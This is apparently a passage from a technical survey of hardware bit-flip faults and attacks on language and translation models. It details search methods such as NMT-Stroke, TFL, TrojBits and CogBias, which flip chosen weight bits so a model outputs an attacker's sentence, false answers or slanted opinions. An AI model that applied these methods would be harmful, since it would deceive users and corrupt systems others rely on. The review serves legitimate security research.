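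In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) reached similar results with LLMFI, a tool that injects faults at a chosen place and moment. They tested three models of 4 to 9 billion parameters in FP16. Flipping the top exponent bit in computed values lowered one model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 84.00% to 62.79%. For other bits, accuracy stayed between 80.46% and 92.89%, though the upper figure is probably a misprint because it is well above the undamaged score. They also flipped bits in the same model's stored weights. Its average score over 13 tasks fell from 65.5% to 64.0% after one random flip and to 61.9% after two in the same weight. The second flip roughly doubled the loss, as one would expect if most of the damage comes from hits on a single bit.

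Number formats differ in how often a random flip hits the top exponent bit and in how much that flip changes the weight. FP16 has only five exponent bits, so the flip multiplies a small weight by 65,536, turning 0.02 into about 1,311. In BF16 and FP32, it multiplies the weight by about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A random flip is also more likely to hit the top exponent bit in BF16 than in FP32, because it is one of 16 bits rather than one of 32. Sun and colleagues found FP16 the most tolerant and BF16 the least, on tasks that included translation. The versions of Qwen2.5-7B with 8-bit and 4-bit integer weights kept nearly 100% of their performance, but the team tested these only on multiple-choice questions.

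### How activation outliers amplify a small error

Random flips can occasionally ruin a model with integer weights, even though those weights cannot jump to 10³⁸. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested OPT-125M, a small decoder-only language model, with its main weight matrices in INT8. In each trial, each bit of those weights had a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping, which comes to about 200,000 flips per trial given the model's standard dimensions. Perplexity rose above 100 in 26 of 500 trials (5.2%), reaching 6,442 in the worst. In most of the other trials, it stayed close to normal.

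They then narrowed down the flips in some of the failed trials until they found single bits that could ruin the model alone. In the cases they traced, the affected weights all multiplied channel 706 of the input to a feed-forward layer. A channel is one entry of the vector that passes through the model. Channel 706 was an activation outlier, reaching about 6 while the channels around it mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2.

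The amplification follows from how a layer uses its weights. If a weight w multiplies a signal x, and a fault changes the weight by Δw, the output changes by

Δy = x × Δw.

In the INT8 example from the first section, flipping the sign bit changed a weight of 0.015 to −0.625, so Δw was −0.64. The output changes by 0.128 in magnitude when the signal is 0.2, and by 3.84, thirty times as much, when the signal is an outlier of 6. The error then passes to later layers, and it occurs at every token if the outlier does.

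If each failure came from one bit that could ruin the model by itself, a failure rate of 5.2% would imply roughly 180 such bits among some 680 million. A single random flip would then have about a one in 4 million chance of ruining the model, compared with one in 35 for OPUS-MT in FP32. Channel 706 alone feeds over 3,000 weights in that layer, so most flips in weights attached to an outlier must also be harmless, and the size of the signal only partly explains the failures.

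Liu and Chen do not say how many failures they traced, so the link between outliers and failures could rest on a few cases. Their defence, which spreads large signals over many channels, provides stronger evidence. It kept every trial in four larger models from exceeding the perplexity threshold of 100, whereas the same models without it failed in 0.1% to 3.4% of 1,000 trials each. Model size did not predict the failure rate. Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B each received more than 15 million flips per trial, but Llama-2-7B failed once and Qwen2.5-7B failed 34 times. The threshold also allows considerable damage, since a model whose perplexity rose from 8 to 90 would not count as a failure.

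Outlier activations matter less for floating-point weights. Flipping the top exponent bit can raise a weight to around 10³⁶, which is disastrous whether the activation it multiplies is 0.2 or 6. The experiment tested only decoder-only models and measured perplexity, so it is still unclear whether an INT8 copy of T5 or OPUS-MT would have the same kind of weak point.

### Faults in the middle of a calculation

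A particle can also strike a GPU during computation and corrupt a temporary value, which usually does less harm than corrupting a weight. When Sun and colleagues traced both kinds of fault, the corrupted weight changed one entry in every token's vector, and the next layer spread the error to all the other entries. The corrupted temporary value initially affected only one token's vector, and the following normalisation largely suppressed the error. A corrupted weight also remains when the model produces the next token.

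The harm from a momentary error depends on when it occurs and in which layer. Huang and colleagues found that models recovered less often from errors early in an answer than from later ones. In one maths problem, faults at most steps barely mattered, but at two steps they lowered accuracy by up to 10%. They suspect that steps like these produce tokens, such as numbers, that the rest of the reasoning depends on. They also found the last three or four layers more sensitive than earlier ones, because fewer layers remain to correct the error.

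The experiments above change the model's numbers and mostly don't test faults in the program around them. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, instead flipped bits in registers, which hold the values a GPU instruction is using. In six models of up to 3.2 billion parameters, one random fault disturbed 21.7% of runs on average, and eight faults disturbed 85.6%. Most of the disturbances were crashes. Registers often hold memory addresses, and a flipped bit in an address can make it point to memory the program is not allowed to use.

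Silent data corruption occurs when a program finishes normally but returns a wrong result, without the warning a crash would give. In a separate test with 3,000 single faults per model, Chai and colleagues counted 200 silent errors, or about 1% of runs if that number covers all six models. Flipping the top exponent bit raised the silent error rate to as much as 24.2%, compared with less than 1% for low-order bits.

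Chai and colleagues found normalisation the most tolerant part of the model and the output head the most sensitive, but in OPUS-MT most flips in normalisation weights were fatal. The two experiments damaged different things. Cai and colleagues changed the top exponent bit of a stored gain, which distorted every vector passing through it. Chai and colleagues changed a random bit in a temporary value, which affected the calculation only once. Normalisation can therefore tolerate temporary errors and still fail badly when its own weights are wrong.

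Rates of silent corruption are hard to compare between papers. Chai and colleagues count any token that differs from the undamaged output, so even a perfect synonym counts as an error. Sun and colleagues compare maths answers with the correct solution, so an answer can count as corrupted even if the undamaged model would have made the same mistake.

Modeling a fault as a single bit flip is also a simplification. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) modeled faults in a GPU's logic gates over more than three million simulator hours and found that single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors. Some faults produced NaN, infinity or zero instead. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes silent corruption as undetected by ECC and warns that even isolated events can harm a model during training.

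Many of these faults are temporary. *Concurrent Linguistic Error Detection (CLED)* (2024) considers bit flips in the copies of weights that a processor keeps while it works. Running the same input again removes these errors by reloading the weights from main memory, but it doesn't remove flips in main memory itself.

### The errors a reader would see

Repeated or meaningless tokens are easy to notice, and so is a change of language. Huang and colleagues found that one of their models, trained mainly on English and Chinese, sometimes switched from English to Chinese after a fault, but they do not report how often. Their two multilingual tests provide little other evidence about translation because both used multiple-choice questions. One of them included languages such as Estonian and Haitian Creole and had two options per question. The undamaged models averaged only 55.7% on it, close to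 the 50% expected from guessing, so faults could not lower their accuracy much further.

Fluent mistakes are more dangerous. In one of Sun and colleagues' maths examples, a fault changed a plus sign to a minus sign, and the model continued with an orderly calculation that ended in the wrong answer. The equivalent in a translation would be a lost "not" or a changed number. None of these experiments measured how often such errors occur in translations, and BLEU might miss many of them. In the router test, faults changed the choice of experts in 78.6% of runs, and 47.4% of those runs produced at least one different token. About 37% of all translations therefore changed, but BLEU fell by only 2.1%. Many of the changes may have been harmless rewordings, but the paper does not report how many altered the meaning.

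Random faults can produce gibberish, crashes and occasional plausible errors, but none of these experiments produced a sentence that someone had specified in advance. Random faults are very unlikely to do so. In their main tests, Cai and colleagues needed 39 to 79 selected bit flips to make a model give one fixed sentence for every input. The model that needed 39 has about 8 billion weight bits in FP32, so a random flip has about a one in 200 million chance of hitting one of those 39. Other combinations of bits would probably work too, but random faults would still have to hit dozens of suitable bits and miss the far more numerous bits that turn the output into gibberish.

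## Forcing one chosen sentence for every input

An attacker who wants the model to output a particular sentence has to search for the right bits to flip, because random flips are unreliable. Cai and colleagues presented one such search, NMT-Stroke, at a security symposium in September 2021. Their example is a German version of the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. The intact model translates it as "It is the best of times, it was the worst of times", while the attacked model outputs "Try again, fail again, Fail better" and should do the same for any other German sentence.

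### The objective

NMT-Stroke lowers the cross-entropy between the model's output and the target output. Training uses the same loss, but with correct translations. Written out in the usual way for a target output y₁ to yₙ and a set X of source sentences, it is

L = −(1 / (n × |X|)) Σ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

where the sum covers every sentence x in X and every position i, and |X| is the number of sentences. In training, each source sentence has its own translation, so the model has to use the source to get a low loss. In NMT-Stroke, all the source sentences have the same y. Nothing in the source helps to predict it, and the loss is lowest when the model ignores the source altogether.

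The attack can succeed without the loss reaching zero. If the decoder always picks the most probable token, it will pick a target token whose probability is above one half, which means a −log P below 0.69. A token with a probability of one in 10,000 has a −log P of 9.2. The search has to raise all n target tokens from unlikely to most probable, including for source sentences it has never used.

*T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020) had already defined the same objective for image classifiers, in an "N-to-1" attack that makes a model assign images from every class to a single class. A classifier makes one choice per image, whereas a translation model has to choose the attacker's token at every position from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. A fluent target makes this somewhat easier, because the decoder has learned which words tend to follow which. Cai and colleagues did not examine how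 the altered models ignore the source, so it is unclear whether the flips mainly block information from the encoder or strengthen the target's words in the decoder.

### How the search chooses a bit

Each round starts with a backward pass to compute gradients. In each layer, the search makes one shortlist of the weights with the largest gradients and another of the weights with the largest absolute values. It estimates the effect of each bit flip by multiplying the gradient by the change in the weight, and selects the flip with the best estimate as that layer's candidate. The search then tests each candidate in turn by flipping the bit, measuring the actual loss and flipping the bit back. It keeps the flip that gave the lowest loss, and the next round starts from the altered model. The attack counts as successful when more than 90% of outputs match the target exactly and BLEU against the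 target is above 85.

This layer-by-layer search comes from *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), which used it on image classifiers to raise the loss rather than lower it. Those classifiers had integer weights, and flipping a given bit of an integer weight changes it by the same amount whatever its value, so ranking the weights by slope is enough. Flipping an exponent bit multiplies a floating-point weight, so the size of the change depends on the weight's value. Suppose one weight is 0.02 with a slope of 0.4 and another is 300 with a slope of 0.0001. Halving the first should lower the loss by 0.004, and halving the second by 0.015, but a shortlist based only on slopes could miss the second. This problem is most serious for T5, which has some weights in the hundreds.

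NMT-Stroke considers only four bits of each weight: the sign bit and the three lowest exponent bits. Flipping the sign bit changes the weight's sign. Flipping one of the exponent bits changes the exponent by 1, 2 or 4, which multiplies or divides the weight by 2, 4 or 16. For a weight of 0.02, the four possible flips give −0.02, 0.01, 0.08 and 0.32.

| Bit flipped | New value | Change | Predicted change in loss, slope −0.4 | Predicted change in loss, slope 0.4 |
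| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign | −0.02 | −0.04 | +0.016 | −0.016 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.01 | −0.01 | +0.004 | −0.004 |
| Second exponent bit | 0.08 | +0.06 | −0.024 | +0.024 |
| Third exponent bit | 0.32 | +0.30 | −0.12 | +0.12 |
| Top exponent bit (not allowed) | 6.8 × 10³⁶ | +6.8 × 10³⁶ | −2.7 × 10³⁶ | +2.7 × 10³⁶ |

The last row shows why the search has to leave out the top exponent bit. Its predicted effect would be larger than any other candidate's, but the prediction is meaningless for such a large change. Cai and colleagues excluded this bit because, in their earlier tests, flipping it either changed nothing or produced unnatural text. They also excluded the exponent bits in between. Those bits are already 1 in most weights, so flipping one divides the weight by at least 256 and leaves it close to zero.

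The table also shows a weakness in the published pseudocode. For each weight, it picks the bit with the largest change before multiplying by the slope. If "largest" refers to the size of the change, it would pick the third exponent bit for the weight of 0.02 even when the slope is 0.4 and the flip would raise the loss. The sign flip, which would lower the loss, would never become a candidate. Measuring the actual loss keeps the search from accepting many bad flips, but it cannot recover a good one that the search has already discarded.

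Cai and colleagues say they identify the smallest number of bits to flip, but their method cannot guarantee this. It picks the best single flip in each round, so it might miss a flip that looks poor on its own but works well with later ones. The reported numbers of flips are therefore upper limits on what an attacker needs.

### Results for six combinations of model and language

For the main test, Cai and colleagues picked one English sentence at random from the WMT14 translation data. They used it as the target for the two OPUS-MT models, which translate into English, and translated it into German and French to make the targets for T5. They ran the altered models on 3,000 test sentences. The flips per token in the table are the number of flips without Rowhammer limits divided by the length of the target.

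| Model | Languages | Tokens in target | Flips | Flips per token | Exact match | BLEU against target | Flips with Rowhammer limits | Exact match with Rowhammer limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5-small | English–German | 14 | 43 | 3.1 | 98.81% | 96.11 | 77 | 94.91% |
| T5-small | English–French | 21 | 79 | 3.8 | 96.80% | 87.40 | 93 | 97.30% |
| T5-base | English–German | 14 | 58 | 4.1 | 98.99% | 92.58 | 63 | 98.18% |
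| T5-base | English–French | 21 | 39 | 1.9 | 98.21% | 88.24 | 48 | 91.31% |
| OPUS-MT | German–English | 16 | 57 | 3.6 | 98.78% | 89.59 | 80 | 97.00% |
| OPUS-MT | French–English | 16 | 76 | 4.8 | 91.98% | 95.76 | 66 | 91.82% |

The attack reached both thresholds in every setting, with 39 to 79 flips and exact match rates of 92% to 99%. In the same team's random tests, flips of these kinds had seemed harmless even 10,000 at a time, but 57 selected flips made OPUS-MT give one English sentence for nearly any German input. Researchers therefore can't infer much about a model's resistance to chosen faults from its tolerance of random ones.

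The effect also carried over to sentences not used in the search. Cai and colleagues used batches of 32 inputs and do not say whether these came from the 3,000 test sentences, but even if they did, one batch would be only about 1% of the test.

T5-base has about three times as many parameters as T5-small, but it was not consistently harder to attack. Attacking T5-base took 15 more flips for German and 40 fewer for French. With only one target sentence, these differences could easily be due to chance.

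For T5-small translating into French, 96.80% of the outputs were identical to the target, but BLEU was only 87.40. An average over sentences would be at least 96.8, so BLEU must pool the word counts of all the outputs, which means that a long wrong output lowers the score more than a short one. If the wrong outputs shared no words with the target, they must have been over four times as long as the target on average. The same calculation gives more than nine times for OPUS-MT from German, where about 37 of the 3,000 outputs were wrong. Most of the text in those outputs was probably runaway text, such as a phrase repeated up to the length limit. Only OPUS-MT from French had a BLEU score above its exact match rate, so many of its roughly 240 wrong outputs must have been close to the target.

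### What the Rowhammer limits changed

In a second set of runs, the search considered only bits in positions that Rowhammer could flip on the team's DDR3 machine. The paper's text describes the resulting increase as slight and gives a range of 48 to 80 flips, but its table lists 93 for T5-small translating into French. The average rose by about a fifth, from 59 to 71 flips, while the number for T5-small translating into German rose by almost four fifths.

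The French–English OPUS-MT model needed fewer flips with the limits (66) than without them (76). This confirms that the search does not find the smallest set of bits, because the unrestricted search could have chosen the same 66. Cai and colleagues noticed that the unrestricted search selected several bits in normalisation layers. They suspect that too many flips there send the loss in a wrong direction, so that the search needs more flips to compensate.

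The limits discourage such clusters because normalisation weights are few and sit close together in memory. Weak cells are scattered, so a memory page with a weak cell at one particular position is much easier to find than a page with weak cells at several particular positions. Cai and colleagues report that their restricted search tended to spread its flips across pages.

### Longer targets and other sentences

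The main test used targets of 14 to 21 tokens. To see how length affects the attack, Cai and colleagues chose other targets of 10 to 40 tokens for T5-small (English–German) and OPUS-MT (German–English).

| Tokens in target | T5-small: flips | T5-small: flips per token | OPUS-MT: flips | OPUS-MT: flips per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26 | 2.6 | 33 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 43 | 2.2 | 124 | 6.2 |
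| 30 (OPUS-MT: 32) | 190 | 6.3 | 291 | 9.1 |
| 40 | 332 | 8.3 | Thresholds not reached, 400 flips listed | – |

For T5-small, a target four times as long took nearly thirteen times as many flips, so the number of flips per token more than tripled. This is partly because an exact match requires every token to be right. If errors at different positions were independent, a 90% exact match rate would allow an error rate of about 1.05% per token in a 10-token sentence, but only about 0.26% in a 40-token one. Each additional flip also affects the tokens that earlier flips had already corrected, so the search may have to correct some of them again.

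According to the paper's abstract, NMT-Stroke can divert a translation to an arbitrary natural sentence. This claim is too strong for OPUS-MT, because the search failed to force a 40-token sentence, which is long but not unusual in news or legal text. The paper's text places the failure above 40 tokens, but its table shows it at 40. On T5-small, the 40-token attack barely passed the threshold, with an exact match rate of 90.13%.

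Long target sentences would also be harder to force by flipping bits in real memory, because each extra page the attacker disturbs adds a risk of accidentally flipping a top exponent bit.

The number of flips needed also depends on the target sentence. Cai and colleagues collected 100 different targets of 15 tokens each, and the attack succeeded on all of them. It took from 22 to 131 flips for T5-small and from 17 to 103 for T5-base, about a sixfold range for each, and from 57 to 171 for OPUS-MT, a threefold range. Cai and colleagues do not report which sentences needed the most flips. Common phrases may need fewer because the decoder already assigns a high probability to their words in that order, but nobody appears to have tested this.

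The spread makes some of the other results less certain. The length test seems to have used one sentence for each length, so the difference between 26 flips at 10 tokens and 43 at 20 could come entirely from the wording. The rise to 332 flips is too large to explain that way, since no 15-token target took T5-small more than 131. The main test's figure of 39 to 79 flips also looks favourable to the attacker. The German–English OPUS-MT model needed 57 flips for its 16-token target, as many as the easiest of the 100 shorter targets on OPUS-MT.

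Cai and colleagues conclude that OPUS-MT is more robust than T5, and both tests support this. They do not explain the difference. T5's very large weights may allow the search to find flips with larger effects, because multiplying or dividing a weight of 300 changes it by hundreds, while nearly all of OPUS-MT's weights are below 2.

### How long the attack would go unnoticed

Cai and colleagues wanted an attack that people would not notice. A forced sentence reads like a normal translation, whereas a model that repeats "of" looks broken at once. The team took the target from a collection of sentences written or translated by people, so any output that matches it is fluent, and this fluency is not an experimental finding. They did not ask readers whether they noticed anything wrong.

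A reader who sees only one output and cannot read the source language may well be fooled, but a second translation would reveal the attack. With exact match rates of 92% to 99%, two unrelated sentences would both produce the target in roughly 85% to 98% of cases. Translation software often splits a document into sentences, so a page of 20 sentences would come back as about 20 copies of the target sentence. On a shared service, every other user would receive that sentence too.

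Other researchers have noticed the same problem. *Exploring the Robustness of NMT Systems to Nonsensical Inputs* (2019) looked for source sentences whose translation stays the same after several words are changed. It warns that users may lose trust in a system that translates two completely different sentences identically. For image classifiers, *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) objects that T-BFA may not be stealthy enough for real applications because it affects many inputs. The objection is stronger for translation, because people usually read translations but may not look at every photograph they sort with a classifier.

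Common measures of fluency would not detect the problem. In *SilentStriker*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate how natural each response of an attacked model sounded, from 0 for gibberish to 100 for perfectly natural language. Ratings like this are given to each response separately, so NMT-Stroke's sentence would score high even if the attacked model had already produced it a thousand times.

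The BLEU scores after the attack can also be misleading. Cai and colleagues describe them in their introduction as measuring "post-attack translation quality", but a score of 96 against the attacker's sentence means the model has almost entirely stopped translating. They do not report BLEU against the correct translations, but it must be close to zero because one sentence cannot share many words with 3,000 different references. At an exact match rate of 98.78%, at most 37 of the 3,000 outputs could still be translations of their source, and many of those were probably runaway text. The collateral damage is nearly total because the loss contains no term that rewards correct translations.

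An attack on T5 could also damage translation into languages other than the one attacked, because a single T5 model translates from English into several languages. Cai and colleagues attacked German and French separately and report results only for the language they attacked, so it is unknown whether a model that always gives one German sentence would still translate into French, give the German sentence there too, or produce gibberish.

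NMT-Stroke could still cause harm where a single output matters and nobody compares it with others, for example when someone translates one urgent message on their own device. It could also disable a translation service, but an attacker who wants only that could flip one top exponent bit instead of finding several dozen exact positions. A lasting deception would require a different objective, in which the model translates normally most of the time and gives the false answer only for selected inputs.

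### The assumption of 64-bit weights

Cai and colleagues describe the models' weights as 64-bit numbers, but the published models use 32 bits. The file listing for Helsinki-NLP's *opus-mt-de-en*, the German–English OPUS-MT model, shows a 298 MB weight file stored in PyTorch's 32-bit type. The team ran the models in PyTorch, which also defaults to 32 bits according to its *torch.set_default_dtype* documentation, so someone would have to convert the model deliberately to get 64-bit weights.

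The file size also casts doubt on the paper's count of 104 million parameters. At four bytes per weight, the 298 MB file holds about 75 million weights. The difference of about 30 million is close to the size of one matrix with 512 entries for each of 58,000 tokens, so the team may have double-counted the matrix shared by the embeddings and the output head.

The mistaken format probably has little effect on the search without Rowhammer limits, because the sign bit and the three lowest exponent bits do the same thing in both formats. The memory layout differs, however. A 4 KB page holds 512 weights of 64 bits or 1,024 weights of 32 bits, and the bits that the search may flip sit at different positions in the page. With 32-bit weights, each page would have twice as many eligible positions, which should make it easier to find ones that match vulnerable cells. If the team mapped 64-bit weights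 onto memory, its count of 48 to 93 flips does not apply to the models people download, though the counts for those models may be similar.

### Replications and later work

NMT-Stroke appears to have no published replication. Repeating it exactly would be difficult because the paper does not link to any code, give the sizes of the two shortlists, or specify whether the decoder used greedy or beam search. No later work appears to have flipped weight bits to force an encoder-decoder model to output a chosen sentence, whether in translation, summarisation or speech recognition.

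Research on bit-flip attacks has moved to decoder-only language models, and most of it has aims other than forcing a chosen sentence. *SilentStriker* cites NMT-Stroke but tests general language models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and it tries to make their answers wrong without choosing the output. Xu and colleagues argue that generated text cannot be used directly in the loss because its length and content vary. This applies only when the attacker has no particular answer in mind, since NMT-Stroke avoids the problem by fixing the text in advance. *SBFA* (2025), which looks for a single flip that ruins a model, describes bit-flip attacks on large language models as little explored. Almalky and colleagues still explain targeted attacks with the example of a model that always predicts one class.

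In 2026, Guo and colleagues wrote that no work had yet demonstrated a targeted bit-flip attack on a large language model. Whether NMT-Stroke is a counterexample depends on how "targeted" and "large language model" are defined. It forced a chosen output, which is more control than most later attacks have achieved, but the attacker could not choose which inputs to affect, and the largest model attacked had only 248 million parameters. Nobody has shown that its search would work on a translation model with billions of parameters, or on one that processes the source and translation as a single sequence.

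Attacks on the input have come closer to reproducing the effect on encoder-decoder models. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) found phrases that spoil the translation of almost any sentence they follow. One kind often makes the system drop the phrase and all the text after it. *Muting Whisper* (2024) describes a short piece of audio that makes Whisper, a speech recognition model, produce an empty transcript, and the same piece works across different recordings and even different speech tasks. An empty transcript is also a fixed output for every input, though a much simpler one than a 16-token sentence. These attacks need no access to the machine's memory, but the attacker has to add the phrase or audio to each input. NMT-Stroke leaves the input unchanged and affects everyone who uses the altered copy of the model.

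## Forcing a chosen answer for selected inputs

A lasting deception has to leave almost all of a model's outputs alone. Write f for the intact model, f′ for the altered one, S for the set of inputs the attacker has selected, and t(x) for the output the attacker wants for input x. The objective is then

f′(x) = t(x) if x is in S, and f′(x) = f(x) for every other x.

NMT-Stroke is the special case in which S contains every input and t(x) is always the same sentence. With a smaller S, the altered model cannot simply ignore its input, because only the input determines which half of the formula applies. All inputs also share the same weights, so a flip that moves one answer towards the attacker's text tends to move other answers too. A search for such flips therefore has to balance two terms, for example by minimising

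L = L_attack(inputs in S) + λ × L_damage(other inputs).

The second term grows with collateral damage (the loss of quality on inputs the attacker did not mean to affect), and λ sets how much that damage counts.

Published attacks select their inputs in different ways. TFL targets particular questions, so the attacker has to guess what somebody will ask. TrojBits targets every text that contains a trigger, such as a rare word. Somebody has to write the trigger, but the rest of the text can be anything. Flip-Agent targets agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps and call outside tools such as a shop's search function. Its trigger can be in the input to one of those steps, such as a list of search results that the user never sees. No published test of these three attacks uses a translation model.

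### How TFL chooses its flips

TFL, which Guo and colleagues published in February 2026, makes a general language model give a false answer to a chosen question. For instance, it can make the model answer that the first president of the United States was William Henry Harrison, who was the ninth.

The loss in NMT-Stroke counts every token of the target sentence, while TFL counts only the keywords:

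L_T = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | x, i),

where the sum covers the N positions at which the target answer has a keyword. In "The first president of the United States was John Adams", only "John" and "Adams" count. The model would have produced the other words anyway. The attacker gives up some control in return, because the aim is an answer that contains the keywords, not one that matches a text word for word.

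Each round of the search adds one flip. It starts by giving every weight an impact score, which comes from the same team's earlier attack, *SBFA*:

impact = |∂L/∂w| × largest allowed |Δw|.

A flip is allowed only if the new value stays between the smallest and largest weights in the same layer. In a layer with weights from −1 to 1, flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 in FP16 would give 32,768, which is out of range. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, which is the largest change allowed. This rule serves the same purpose as the fixed list of four bits in NMT-Stroke, but it adapts to each layer and also works for integer weights.

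Scoring every weight of an 8-billion-parameter model this way could take months. The search avoids most of this work because no allowed flip can change a weight by more than the layer's range, so a weight's score can't exceed its slope times that range. The search goes through a layer's weights from the steepest slope down and stops once this limit falls below the hundredth-best score found so far. On a 14-billion-parameter model, this reduced the number of scores computed from 14.8 billion to 15,569.

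The impact score uses absolute values, so it cannot distinguish a flip that lowers the loss from one that raises it. The search settles that by trying each of the 100 best candidates and computing

utility = relative fall in the target loss − relative loss of quality on unrelated data.

The unrelated data is usually MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Suppose one flip cuts the target loss by 60%, from 7.5 to 3.0, and lowers MMLU accuracy by a relative 10%, from 70% to 63%. Its utility is 0.5. Another flip cuts the target loss by 80% but lowers accuracy by a relative 60%, so its utility is 0.2 and the first flip is better.

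Guo and colleagues, however, write that they select the flip with the lowest utility and that more negative values are better. Under their printed formula, this rule would select the flip that does the most damage and helps the attack least, so either the formula or the rule has the wrong sign. Since the attack works, the mistake is probably in the paper, not the program.

### Results on two questions

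The experiments used three models, each in INT8 and BF16, and two questions, one asking for the first US president and the other for the world's highest mountain. The false answer to the first was John Adams or William Henry Harrison, depending on the model, and the false answer to the second was Mount Chimborazo. In the main tests, the search could flip bits only in the output head, and it succeeded in all six combinations of model and format with 3 to 14 flips.

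Guo and colleagues describe the attacked models' performance on other tasks as very high, but do not report the models' scores before the attack. Xu and colleagues measured the same three models, in INT8, before running their own attack. The tests are DROP (questions about a passage), GSM8K (grade-school maths) and TriviaQA (general knowledge).

| Model | Flips | DROP before | DROP after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | TriviaQA before | TriviaQA after |
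| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13 / 14 | 49.3 | 56 / 54 | 65.7 | 65 / 75 | 74.8 | 36 / 37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 / 3 | 68.2 | 76 / 71 | 76.0 | 81 / 85 | 70.9 | 48 / 52 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7 / 7 | 65.1 | 62 / 67 | 83.2 | 65 / 68 | 74.7 | 52 / 51 |

The pairs are for INT8 and BF16, following the labels in the main results, but other tables in the paper label several of the INT8 figures as BF16. One table also lists DeepSeek's TriviaQA score as 62, while two others list it as 52.

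Two of the attacked models scored higher than the unattacked ones on DROP and mostly on GSM8K. The flips are unlikely to have improved them, so the two teams must have run the tests differently, and a gap of several points means little. The gap on TriviaQA is harder to dismiss, at 19 to 39 points, and the TFL experiments contain further evidence that it is real. Qwen3-8B scored 62% on TriviaQA after the three flips that forced only the mountain answer, but 49% after the single flip that forced only the president answer. Both runs presumably used the same test, so if the mountain flips did not raise the score, the single flip lowered it by at least 13 points.

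The structure of the output head suggests why. The head computes the score of a token t as

score(t) = Σ Wₜⱼ hⱼ,

where h is the model's final vector and Wₜⱼ are the weights belonging to that token. If a flip changes one of these weights by Δ, the token's score changes by Δ × hⱼ at every position in every text. A flip that raises "William" for the president question will also raise it for other questions that produce a similar entry hⱼ, and these are likely to be questions about people. TriviaQA has many answers that are names. The answers in GSM8K are numbers, and in DROP the model can draw on the passage. Guo and colleagues did not examine which answers changed, so this explanation is untested.

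The damage might be different in T5 and OPUS-MT, where the same flip would also alter the word's embedding.

The penalty for collateral damage helped in most cases. When the search covered every layer of DeepSeek without the penalty, it ruined the model and still failed to force the answers within 50 flips. With the penalty, it needed 9 flips, and the model still scored 62% on GSM8K. But on Llama, the all-layer search with the penalty forced both answers in 4 flips while reducing the model's score to zero on GSM8K and 6% on TriviaQA. TFL counts that as a success because its criterion covers only the two target questions.

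Ranking by slope alone did worse than ranking by impact score. Without the range rule, the first flip caused a runtime error in all three models. With the rule, ranking by slope alone took 8, 20 and 41 flips, compared with 4, 7 and 13 for the impact score.

### Why plausible answers are cheaper

Guo and colleagues also tried to make Qwen3-8B answer "Sakiko", a Japanese name, and "Mount Anon". These unrelated answers took far more flips.

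| False answer | Average loss per keyword token before the attack | Equivalent probability | Flips | TriviaQA after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| William Henry Harrison | 7.50 | 1 in 1,800 | 1 | 49% |
| Sakiko | 15.39 | 1 in 4.8 million | 8 | 33% |
| Mount Chimborazo | 3.88 | 1 in 48 | 3 | 62% |
| Mount Anon | 14.09 | 1 in 1.3 million | 14 | 36% |
| Both plausible answers | 5.69 | 1 in 300 | 4 | 48% |
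| Both unrelated answers | 14.75 | 1 in 2.5 million | 32 | 32% |

The attack has to make a false token more probable than the true one, so the starting gap between their scores matters. For the president question, Llama gave "George" a score of 26.4, "John" 17.4 and the first fragment of "Sakiko" 10.3. Softmax turns a difference of d between two scores into a probability ratio of eᵈ, so "John" was about 8,000 times less probable than "George", and the fragment about 10 million times less probable.

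The plausible answers had a further advantage because of how Guo and colleagues chose them. From the 20 highest-scoring tokens at the position where the model would write "George", they picked one that could begin a name, then let the model complete the answer. After "John", Llama continued with "Adams" on its own. The flips therefore mainly have to force one token, whereas for "Sakiko" they have to force several fragments that the model would not normally put together.

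An answer's starting probability only roughly predicts how many flips are needed to force it. Chimborazo started out more probable than Harrison but took three flips instead of one. Forcing the two unrelated answers together took 32 flips, more than the 8 and 14 they needed separately, so some of the flips for one answer probably made the other less likely.

Much of the extra damage came from confining the search to the output head. When the search covered every layer, forcing the two unrelated answers took 21 flips, and Qwen3-8B then scored 70% on DROP, 78% on GSM8K and 49% on TriviaQA, close to its scores after the attack with plausible answers. Forcing an implausible answer therefore takes more flips but need not do much more damage.

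If translation models behave the same way, the easiest wrong words to force would be those that fit the sentence, such as a related noun or a different number. Readers would also be less likely to notice these than unrelated words.

### What two questions can show

Two questions are enough to prove that the attack is possible, but too few to estimate reliably how often it would work. A method that failed on half of all questions would still have a one in four chance of succeeding on both. Testing three models in two formats does little to solve this problem, because every run used the same two questions. Both questions are also short and well known, and each has a single correct answer that the models gave with near certainty.

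TFL includes no test with paraphrases. The search optimised the answer to one exact wording, so it is unknown whether the altered models would also name Harrison when asked who led the country before everyone else. If they would not, an attacker has to predict a user's question word for word. An attack that also worked on paraphrases would reach more people, but it may also change the answers to related questions. For each target, the search used two similar questions whose correct answers were meant to stay the same. Apart from an illustration, Guo and colleagues do not report how the altered models answered them. Those results would have been more informative than the maths scores, because collateral damage is most likely on related questions.

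*Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) targets a whole topic instead of a single question. Its attack, CogBias, tries to make a model favour one side whenever the topic comes up, for example by praising Coca-Cola and disparaging Pepsi. A separate classifier rates how positive the text is about each name, and the attack searches for bit flips that widen the difference. Choosing a single token provides no useful gradient, so the search gives the classifier an average of all the word vectors, weighted by their probabilities, instead of the chosen word's vector. Yan and colleagues report that the slant persists across different wordings of the prompt. The attacker can control the opinion but not the exact words that express it.

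### Triggers, from images to text

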